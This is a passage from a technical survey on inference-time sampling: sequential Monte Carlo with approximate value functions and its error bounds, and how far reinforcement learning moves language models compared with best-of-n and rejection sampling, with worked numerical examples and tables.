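The constant C_act is the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any next token. The constant C_χ² is the largest χ² divergence of π*_h from π̂_h at any length h. It measures the error in V̂, because

χ² = E_*[V̂/V]·E_*[V/V̂] − 1,

where both averages are over prefixes from the target. With exact values it is zero. If V̂ is twice the true value on half of these prefixes and exact on the rest, the averages are 1.5 and 0.75, and C_χ² is only 0.125. Multiplying V̂ by the same factor on all prefixes of one length changes nothing.

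The table uses this value with C_act = 2 and a permitted error of 0.1. The last column gives the largest possible C∞ when no token's probability more than doubles. C∞ is the expected number of complete responses that exact rejection sampling must draw to accept one.

| Response length H | Particles that guarantee an error of 0.1 | Largest possible C∞ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22,500 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 562,500 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
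| 200 | 9 million | 1.6 × 10^60 |

Doubling the length quadruples the number of particles needed but squares the largest possible C∞. At ten tokens, rejecting complete responses requires less sampling by this comparison. The guarantee is vacuous for the particle numbers used in practice. For example, with 32 particles, C_act = 2 and exact values, the bound falls below 1 only for responses of up to three tokens.

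The proof starts from the estimate of Z. Call this estimate Ẑ. If the runs that return a response y are weighted by Ẑ, their average is exactly Z·π*(y). The output would therefore be exact if Ẑ were always equal to Z, and its error is at most half the average relative error of Ẑ. Each round changes a running version of the estimate by a relative amount of at most √(C_act·(C_χ² + 1)/N) on average, and adding up H rounds gives the bound. (The factor of one half does not appear in the published theorem. Keeping it would reduce the particle numbers in the table to a quarter.)

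H counts resampling rounds, and each round can cover several tokens. Resampling a 200-token response after every 20 tokens reduces H from 200 to 10 and H² by a factor of 400. But C_act then applies to whole blocks, and if each token's probability can double, C_act may grow from 2 to 2^20, about a million. Longer blocks therefore help only if the target and the base model differ little within each block.

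Rare but enormous errors in V̂ can make C_χ² infinite. For such cases, Golowich and colleagues prove a second error bound. It replaces C_χ² + 1 with a cap M and adds, for each length h, the probability under the target that π*_h/π̂_h is at least M. If V̂ wrongly gives almost no value to one in 10,000 of the target's prefixes at each of 50 lengths, this adds about 0.005 to the bound. Using more particles does not remove this small term.

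Under the original bound, halving the permitted error takes four times as many particles. If V̂ is within a constant factor of V everywhere, adding a rejection step greatly reduces the computation needed for high accuracy. After each run, the sampler returns the response with probability proportional to Ẑ (capped at 1) and otherwise starts again. For a permitted error of δ, the number of particles per run then grows like H·log(H/δ), and the number of runs like log(1/δ). The total computation is similar to VGB's, but the particles can run in parallel, so each run takes H sequential rounds, whereas VGB takes about H² sequential moves.

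### Limits with perfect and imperfect values

A single guided response samples the target exactly when V̂ is exact, but standard SMC does not. In an example from Golowich and colleagues, the base model writes random bits and each 1 doubles the final weight, so two thirds of the target's bits are ones. SMC with N particles writes each bit independently, with a 1 appearing with probability of about

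2/3 − 0.148/N.

The shortfall arises because SMC divides each weight by the batch total. When a batch happens to contain many ones, the total is larger and each of them counts for less. Soft best-of-n has the same bias, but SMC repeats it in every round.

With 32 particles, 66.2% of the bits are ones instead of 66.7%. Over H bits, the expected shortfall in ones grows in proportion to H, while the standard deviation of their number grows only with √H. A normal approximation gives a total variation distance of about 0.126·√H/N for N particles, so N must grow in proportion to √H to keep the error fixed. For 200 bits and an error of 0.05, about 36 particles are enough, whereas the general guarantee would require 21 million. The gap is partly because the example is easy, but Golowich and colleagues leave open how much the guarantee can be improved.

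A modified algorithm removes the bias by not normalizing the particles' weights by a shared total. It picks a particle at random, proposes a next token and accepts it with probability proportional to V̂(y_≤h)/V̂(y_<h), repeating this until it has accepted N extended particles. The error is at most the sum of √χ² over all lengths, divided by √N, and is zero when V̂ is exact, even with N = 1. If V̂ is 10% too high or 10% too low with equal chance, C_χ² is about 0.01. For 200 tokens and an error of 0.1, this bound requires about 40,000 particles, compared with 8 million for standard SMC with C_act = 2. Rejected proposals multiply the work by about C_act.

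Even this version cannot manage with a fixed number of particles at every length when V̂ is imperfect. Golowich and colleagues consider every method that chooses which particles to keep without using the values of longer prefixes. They prove that, for sufficiently long responses, no such method can guarantee a total variation distance of 1/3 with

log H/(4·log log H)

particles, even if V̂ is always within a factor of about 20 of V and no token's probability more than doubles.

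The construction extends the earlier example, in which a single particle fails because the value function is one step late. To make two particles fail, V̂ indicates whether a bit was good only at the end of a long block, and the rest of the block contains the one-particle problem. If both particles have the same first bit, they are right only by chance. If their first bits differ, each faces the one-particle problem alone. Repeating the construction makes any number of particles fail, but requires extremely long responses. The formula stays below two particles until H is about 200 billion, so the theorem has no direct consequence for current response lengths. A method that looks ahead, or returns to earlier text as VGB does, could avoid the limit.

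### Bellman error and the 1/H threshold

The true values V are rarely known, so it is easier to check V̂ against itself than against V. Zhu and Lu do this in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) using the Bellman error, which compares V̂ at a prefix with the average of V̂ over the prefix's one-token extensions under the base model. They assume that, at every prefix, neither number exceeds the other by more than a factor of 1 + ε.

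Small inconsistencies can accumulate. At the end of a response, V̂ equals the exact final weight, but it can be wrong by a factor of 1 + ε one token earlier, (1 + ε)² two tokens earlier, and (1 + ε)^H at the start. If ε stays fixed as responses get longer, this last factor grows exponentially. The 1/H threshold arises because setting ε = c/H keeps the factor, now (1 + c/H)^H, below its limit of e^c at every length.

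Zhu and Lu prove lower and upper bounds on the computation required. They also assume that V̂ changes by at most a factor of L from one token to the next. Without a limit on the Bellman error, any algorithm that guarantees a total variation distance of 1/3 on all such problems needs time of order L^(2H/3). The proof uses problems in which more than half of the target's probability depends on a secret sequence of 2H/3 token choices, and each attempted response tests only one such sequence.

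With a Bellman error of at most ε, the lower bound falls to order (1 + ε)^(2H/3). For SMC with tokens drawn from the base model, a sufficient number of particles is

N = L⁶·H·(1 + ε)^(6(H−1))/(2δ),

where δ is the permitted total variation distance. The table shows only the factors that contain ε.

| H | ε | Lower bound: (1 + ε)^(2H/3) | Upper bound: (1 + ε)^(6(H−1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.05 | 669 | 2 × 10^25 |
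| 1,000 | 0.05 | 1.3 × 10^14 | 10^127 |
| 200 | 1/200 | 1.9 | 386 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1.9 | 400 |

At ε = 1/H the factors hardly depend on length, so the total time for SMC is of order L⁶H²/δ. This is polynomial but can still be large. With L = 2, H = 200, ε = 1/200 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 25 million particles.

The lower bound applies to the worst problem with a given Bellman error, so sampling with a larger error does not always require exponential computation. In the forbidden-letter task, suppose again that V̂ is 10% too high after every a. The Bellman error is about 5% or more at every length, but V̂ stays within 10% of V because the errors do not accumulate. C_χ² is only 0.002, and the guarantee of Golowich and colleagues remains polynomial. The 1/H threshold matters when only the Bellman error of V̂ is known.

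Zhu and Lu also bound the error of a single guided response by 2Hε. They infer that such guidance brings the output closer to the target only when ε is below 1/(2H), but an upper bound on the error cannot establish this. To reach higher accuracy, they add a Metropolis–Hastings correction. The sampler repeatedly generates a complete guided response and switches to it with a probability that compensates for errors in the guidance, otherwise keeping its current response. In the 1/H regime, the number of repetitions grows like log(1/δ). Reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore takes about three times as many repetitions, while the number of particles in their SMC bound increases 100-fold.

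### Tests on prompts and mathematics

Testing these guarantees on a language model requires a target whose distribution is known. Golowich and colleagues used a prompt-switching task with Qwen3-0.6B, in which the exact value of a prefix is its probability under the target prompt divided by its probability under the base prompt. To measure sampling error, they compared the average token log-probabilities of SMC's output with those of true target samples, under both prompts. A difference in these averages shows that the distributions differ, but two different distributions could also have the same averages.

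The first experiment varied only the accuracy of V̂. Both prompts asked for the same short story, and 50 versions of V̂ initially favoured the wrong style, such as that of a news article, before becoming exact at the last token. With 32 particles and 64 tokens, the sampling error had a correlation of 0.81 with the KL divergence of π*_h from π̂_h halfway through the story. In the second experiment, V̂ was exact and the target prompt varied. Even so, SMC had a larger sampling error when the target had a higher KL divergence per token from the base model.

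Both experiments used KL divergence in place of C_act and C_χ², which were too large or too noisy to estimate, so neither tests the numerical bound. Both constants appear to be far larger than the number of particles, so the theorem would guarantee nothing here. In a third experiment with 2 to 128 particles, SMC still had lower error than best-of-n and single guided responses, and its error fell as the number of particles rose.

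For mathematics, the researchers used a small Qwen2.5 model to write solutions and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model to score them. They resampled after blocks of up to 64 tokens on Math500, a set of 500 competition problems, and up to 128 on the harder AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Blocks ended at a line break or full stop where possible, because the reward model scored half-finished sentences unreliably. At the end, SMC returned the particle with the highest score.

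Across 100 runs per problem, SMC with 32 particles was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of Math500 problems and on most AIME problems. The two methods generate similar numbers of tokens, but for Math500 solutions of the maximum 2,048 tokens, SMC makes at least 1,024 reward evaluations, compared with 32 for best-of-32.

On ten Math500 problems, Golowich and colleagues made the reward model's scores more or less extreme and returned a random final particle instead of the best one. Accuracy was often higher when the value estimates had a larger χ² error. They suspect that extreme scores remove wrong partial solutions more thoroughly but also lose some kinds of correct solution.

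A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose half of the partial solutions have a 50% chance of success and the other half have a 10% chance. Resampling in proportion to these exact values draws 83% of particles from the stronger group, and 43% of the finished solutions are correct. Resampling by the squared values raises these figures to 96% and 48%. The χ² error rises from 0 to 0.44 because the weaker group is now underrepresented, but a user who needs only one correct answer is better off. In both the example and the experiment, making the scores more extreme preserved the reward model's ranking of partial solutions. The result is therefore not evidence that a reward model with a worse ranking would do as well.

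## How far reinforcement learning moves the model, compared with sampling

Best-of-n, rejection sampling and sequential Monte Carlo repeat their search for every response, whereas a model trained with reinforcement learning can produce a favoured response in a single draw. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, samples a group of responses to each prompt from the current model and scores them. It then makes the responses that score above the group average more likely and the rest less likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses rewards from an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known answer.

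### Measured divergences

Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n in 2022, using a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Their best-of-n experiments went up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats per response by the log n formula. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence to achieve the same improvement. With d = √KL, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d)

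The constants a and b differ between the methods. Because log d grows slowly, reinforcement learning needs more divergence both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise. When the researchers compared the methods at equal proxy score instead of equal KL, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. They concluded that KL is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation across methods, because training can also change features of the text unrelated to the reward.

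In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) measured KL(π_ref‖trained model) for two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge and Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver writes an equation that reaches a target number. Sampling cost depends on the KL in the opposite direction, KL(trained model‖π_ref). They do not say whether their values are per token or per response, but values above 1,000 nats only make sense as totals per response.

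For best-of-n with continuous rewards, the divergence in this direction is n − 1 − log n, so each measured value corresponds to a value of n. The table also includes supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Model and task | GRPO (nats) | Matching n | Supervised fine-tuning (nats) | Matching n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instructions | 2.6 | 5 | 61.1 | 66 |
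| Llama, knowledge | 4.1 | 7 | 48.4 | 53 |
| Llama, Countdown | 70.6 | 76 | 1,254.7 | 1,263 |
| Qwen, instructions | 1.5 | 4 | 47.8 | 53 |
| Qwen, knowledge | 0.4 | 2 | 9.2 | 13 |
| Qwen, Countdown | 34.9 | 40 | 846.6 | 854 |

By this measure, GRPO moved the models no farther than best-of-n does with 2 to 76 draws. However, 76 draws would not necessarily reproduce the trained model. Best-of-76 is 3.3 nats from the base model in the direction that matters for sampling, but a trained model with the same reverse divergence could be much farther away in that direction. The estimates are rough because they use only 100 evaluation examples. The GRPO runs also included a KL penalty that discouraged large shifts.

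In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that even without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning moved a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model less than supervised fine-tuning did. They argue that reinforcement learning only reweights responses the current model already produces, so among the many models that solve a task, it tends towards one close to the base model. In a toy task with handwritten digits, they could calculate the perfect solution closest to the base model. Supervised training on that solution damaged the model's other abilities even less than reinforcement learning did, which suggests that the choice of target matters more than the algorithm.

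With a pass-or-fail reward, the KL divergence from the base model needed to always succeed can be small. For a problem that the base model solves 1% of the time, the minimum is 4.6 nats, however long the solution is, as with hard constraints. Any further divergence comes from changes that aren't needed to solve the problem, such as a new style or a narrower choice of methods.

For models trained to write long chains of reasoning, the measurements are per token. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares Qwen2.5-32B with two reasoning models trained from it. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint and never exceeds log 2. On competition problems from AIME 2024, this divergence was near zero at more than 83% of token positions for the model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty.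 For the more conservative SimpleRL model, it was near zero at over 98% of positions.

The KL divergence between the trained model and the base model can be large over a whole response even when the two almost agree at most token positions. If 2% of the tokens in a 5,000-token response each contribute 0.5 nats and the rest contribute almost nothing, the total is about 50 nats. Matching the trained model by sampling complete responses from the base model could then take on the order of e^50 draws.

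A small share of the tokens can also account for most of the improvement. In *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the same team generated solutions with a base model and replaced selected tokens with the trained model's choices. Replacing 5% to 30% of the tokens was enough to match the trained model's accuracy on AIME 2024. About 10% was enough when they selected the tokens whose probability training had lowered most. The trained model guides the base model's sampling here, as a value function does in token-by-token guidance.

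With a learned reward, there may be little to gain from a very large divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* models responses as having independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. If the training data consist of M comparisons between responses, no policy within a KL budget of K can gain more than

σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons, the second term is at most 13.3 nats, so a larger KL budget cannot raise this limit. The experiments supported the predicted dependence on M for best-of-n and exponential tilting, but did not test reinforcement learning. The limit also does not apply to an automatic verifier, which provides new information about every response it checks.

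### Why training in stages can go farther

Suppose a task has twenty parts, and the base model passes each part with probability 1/e, or about 37%, if it has passed all the earlier ones. It then passes all twenty with probability e^(−20), so the target is 20 nats from the base model, and rejection sampling takes about 485 million draws per success on average.

Staged training begins by drawing from the base model until a response passes the first part. It trains the model to pass that part every time, then draws from the new model until a response also passes the second part, and so on. Each stage takes e draws on average, so twenty stages take

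20·e ≈ 54 draws.

In this idealised case, the number of draws grows in proportion to the KL divergence instead of exponentially. Training a real model would take more than one accepted response per stage, but even 10,000 per stage would require only 544,000 draws in total, about 900 times fewer than the base model needs for a single success. The final model then succeeds on every draw.

The divergences of the stages add up to 20 nats here because each stage adds a constraint to the previous ones. With a graded reward, the final divergence from the base model can be larger than the sum of the stages' divergences. Suppose training reaches the tilted distribution π_ref·exp(r/β)/Z, takes it as the new reference model and repeats the process with the same β. The second round gives a distribution proportional to π_ref·exp(2r/β), and after k rounds the effective penalty is β/k. If the base model's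 rewards are normally distributed, the KL divergence from the base model is then k² times that of the first round, so twenty stages of one nat each produce a model 400 nats from the base model. When Gao and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, the divergence similarly grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses a practical version of this process, training with GRPO and a KL penalty but periodically resetting the reference model. Both the penalty and the resets are meant to keep long training runs stable. Each reset also lets the model move farther from its starting point, because the penalty no longer counts the distance already covered.

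Staged training works only if intermediate responses earn informative rewards. If the twenty-part task rewards only responses that pass every part, there is a 99.8% chance that a million draws from the base model all earn zero. GRPO then has nothing to reinforce, because no response in a group scores above the average. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard RLVR stalls for this reason on problems at the edge of a model's ability, and proposes a curriculum to overcome this.

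Rewards can also reinforce flawed reasoning. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses tasks in which a flawed chain of reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer. If the base model chooses the correct intermediate step often enough, training reinforces that step. Otherwise, the model can learn the flawed chain instead. For example, a sound method might succeed 20% of the time because the model is still bad at its later steps, while a shortcut succeeds 30% of the time. Training favours the shortcut at first, even if the sound method could eventually succeed every time.

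The model must also be able to store each stage. Fine-tuning can come close to a conditioned distribution without matching it, as in the GUARD experiments, and some such distributions have no efficient token-by-token representation. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, show that a model can store such a distribution at least in part. They drew 50 responses per prompt, kept the one most probable under the model, and fine-tuned the model on these responses. With one sampled response per question, the fine-tuned Phi-3.5-Mini was more accurate than the original model always choosing the most probable next token. The relative improvements were 19% on MATH, 12% on a logic test and 2% on grade-school mathematics, using the best checkpoint from each training run.

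A stage can also lose rare responses that later stages need. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* tests this by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model while excluding the least likely tokens at each position. Even a mild filter that kept the most likely tokens up to a total probability of 95% substantially reduced final accuracy. The least likely tokens are rarely sampled but receive the largest updates when they occur.

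### Lower bounds that include training

Foster and colleagues prove that some problems remain expensive even when a learner can sample from every intermediate model. Their learner works with a family of models

π_θ(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(⟨θ, φ(y)⟩/β),

where φ(y) is a list of d features of the response, θ is a list of d adjustable weights, and ⟨θ, φ(y)⟩ is the weighted sum. The learner can draw from π_θ for any θ it chooses, and it sees the features of each response it draws. For rewards with a range of 1, a learner that makes fewer reward queries than one eighth of the number of possible responses needs, in the worst case, a number of sampling calls of order at least

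min(exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C∞).

The paper summarises this as min(C∞, exp(R_max/β)), which always equals C∞ because C∞ never exceeds the second term. The formal bound can be much smaller, since its exponent is half as large. With β = 0.05 and 8,000 features, the bound is at most on the order of 22,000 calls, whereas exp(1/β) is 485 million.

The hard problem contains one hidden response with a high reward. A model in the family is unlikely to produce it unless θ points in almost exactly the right direction. The learner can try directions one at a time, which takes a number of attempts exponential in d, or sample from the base model until the hidden response appears, which takes about C∞ draws. Staged training does not help because no intermediate model makes the hidden response noticeably more likely. The twenty-part task is easier because passing each part makes the next one easier to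 find.

Foster and colleagues propose SpannerSampling, which draws many responses but at first requests rewards only for pairs whose features differ enough from those of earlier pairs. The number of reward queries is polynomial in d, 1/β and the inverse of the permitted error, and does not depend on C∞, but the number of sampling calls still does and grows with it. SpannerSampling returns a rejection sampler, which also needs about C∞ draws from the base model for each response, ignoring logarithmic factors.

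Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, Foster and colleagues prove that no learner that explores only with models from the family can guarantee both few reward queries and a running time polynomial in d and exp(1/β). The exception is the earlier case of a target with a suitable token-by-token form, where the running time depends on the largest per-token ratio instead of C∞.

The self-improvement paper by Huang and colleagues contains a similar lower bound for what they call sharpening, which trains a model to return the response it already considers most probable. Let C be the average over prompts of one divided by the base model's probability of that response. If the learner draws the same number of responses for every prompt and can look up their probabilities, it needs at least of order

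C·d/ε²

draws in the worst case, where ε is the fraction of prompts on which it may fail and d measures the size of the model family. Fine-tuning on the most probable response from each batch matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. Adapting the number of draws to each prompt can reduce 1/ε² to 1/ε, but the cost still depends on C.

Huang and colleagues also prove that exploration can remove the dependence on C. Their algorithm, a modified version of XPO, trains a sequence of models and adds a bonus for unfamiliar responses. If the base model is an exponential function of d features, the number of queries is polynomial in d, even when C is exponential in d. The guarantee requires the most probable response's probability to exceed the runner-up's by a fixed factor. It also assumes the algorithm can look up the base model's probability of any response, even ones it has never drawn.

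This result does not contradict Foster and colleagues' result, because it uses a reward that the algorithm can calculate for any response and counts only queries, not the computation needed to find the best model at each step. Their hardness result implies that XPO cannot run efficiently in general for this kind of model family.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

The lower bounds describe worst cases, and researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning does to actual reasoning models. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) compares base models with versions trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), across several model families, sizes, benchmarks and training algorithms. It measures pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt,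 but the base models matched or overtook them with many attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base models could already generate all the trained models' reasoning paths, and that training reduced the range of problems the models could solve.

An invented example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the base model solves half the problems with probability 0.3 per attempt and the other half with probability 0.01. Training raises the first probability to 0.9 and lowers the second to 0.0001.

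| Attempts (k) | Base model pass@k | Trained model pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.155 | 0.450 |
| 10 | 0.534 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.817 | 0.505 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.548 |

A user who makes one attempt should prefer the trained model, while a user with a reliable verifier and 100 attempts should prefer the base model.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most probable next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. With sampling instead, the base model solved 23.5% of these problems on the first attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. This supports the view that training makes the model more likely to use abilities it already has. However, the test provides little evidence about hard problems, because the base model needed only a few attempts for most of these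 29. Another 2,000 training steps also had some effect on reasoning, raising accuracy under lenient grading from 30.0% to 40.8%, beyond the gains from better formatting.

Reinforcement learning may improve a model by changing which method it tries. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) assumes that a model first selects a reasoning pattern and then produces an answer, and that training changes only the selection. The second assumption is based on the paper's experiments, in which the success rate within each pattern often stayed stable. Suppose a model uses a good pattern 10% of the time, with an 80% success rate, and a bad one 90% of the time, with a 5% success rate. Its overall success rate is 12.5%. Always choosing the good pattern raises this to 80% and requires a KL divergence from the base model of only log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. Going beyond 80% would require the model to get better at using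 the pattern.

If reinforcement learning only concentrates abilities the base model already has, a good sampler should achieve similar results without training. Karan and Du (2025) test this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by drawing from a sharpened base model, whose response probabilities are proportional to π_ref(y)^α with α > 1. This is the exponentially tilted distribution with log π_ref as the reward and β = 1/(α − 1). They sample from it with a Markov chain that repeatedly regenerates part of a response and accepts or rejects the change. They report that the sampler's single-attempt accuracy nearly matched, and sometimes exceeded, that of reinforcement learning.

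Huang and colleagues had tested a simpler form of sharpening, drawing up to 50 responses and returning the most probable one. This beat a single random draw for every combination of model and task they tried, and most of the gains came within 10 or 20 draws. Both results show that a single draw understates what a base model can do. Neither rules out that reinforcement learning can do more, because two methods with similar average scores can solve different problems.

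*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides the most direct counterexample. It uses Manufactoria-HAS, a family of 742 training and 100 test problems. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had a full pass rate of 0% on this family even with 128 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning in stages, it reached 100%. The paper also cites ProRL, an earlier project in which prolonged training improved results on letter-based puzzles that the base model did poorly on.

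If the starting model's 0% success rate covers all 100 test problems, it failed 12,800 times in a row. By the 3/n rule, its average success probability is then below 0.023% at 95% confidence. A trained model that always succeeds would be at least 8.4 nats from the starting model on average, which is farther than the grade-school problems require. The staged approach fits the earlier argument for how training can cover such a distance.

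Yue and colleagues' finding is compatible with this counterexample. Standard RLVR learns from what the current model gets right, so it mostly strengthens existing solutions, while staged training can provide a signal when the full task gives none. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* proposes counting a model's ability as extended if, after training, it can solve problems that it previously could not solve with the same large sampling budget.

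The size of the sampling budget matters because a language model gives every possible response some probability, however small. With 128 attempts, it is hard to distinguish a problem that the base model solves once in 100,000 tries from one that it solves once in a trillion, even though only the first is within reach of a large sampling run. When a test checks only the final answer, however, very large budgets make it easy to succeed by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniformly random guessing would solve 12% of problems within 128 attempts and 63% within 1,000. High pass@k on such a test is therefore evidence of reasoning ability only if someone also checks the reasoning.
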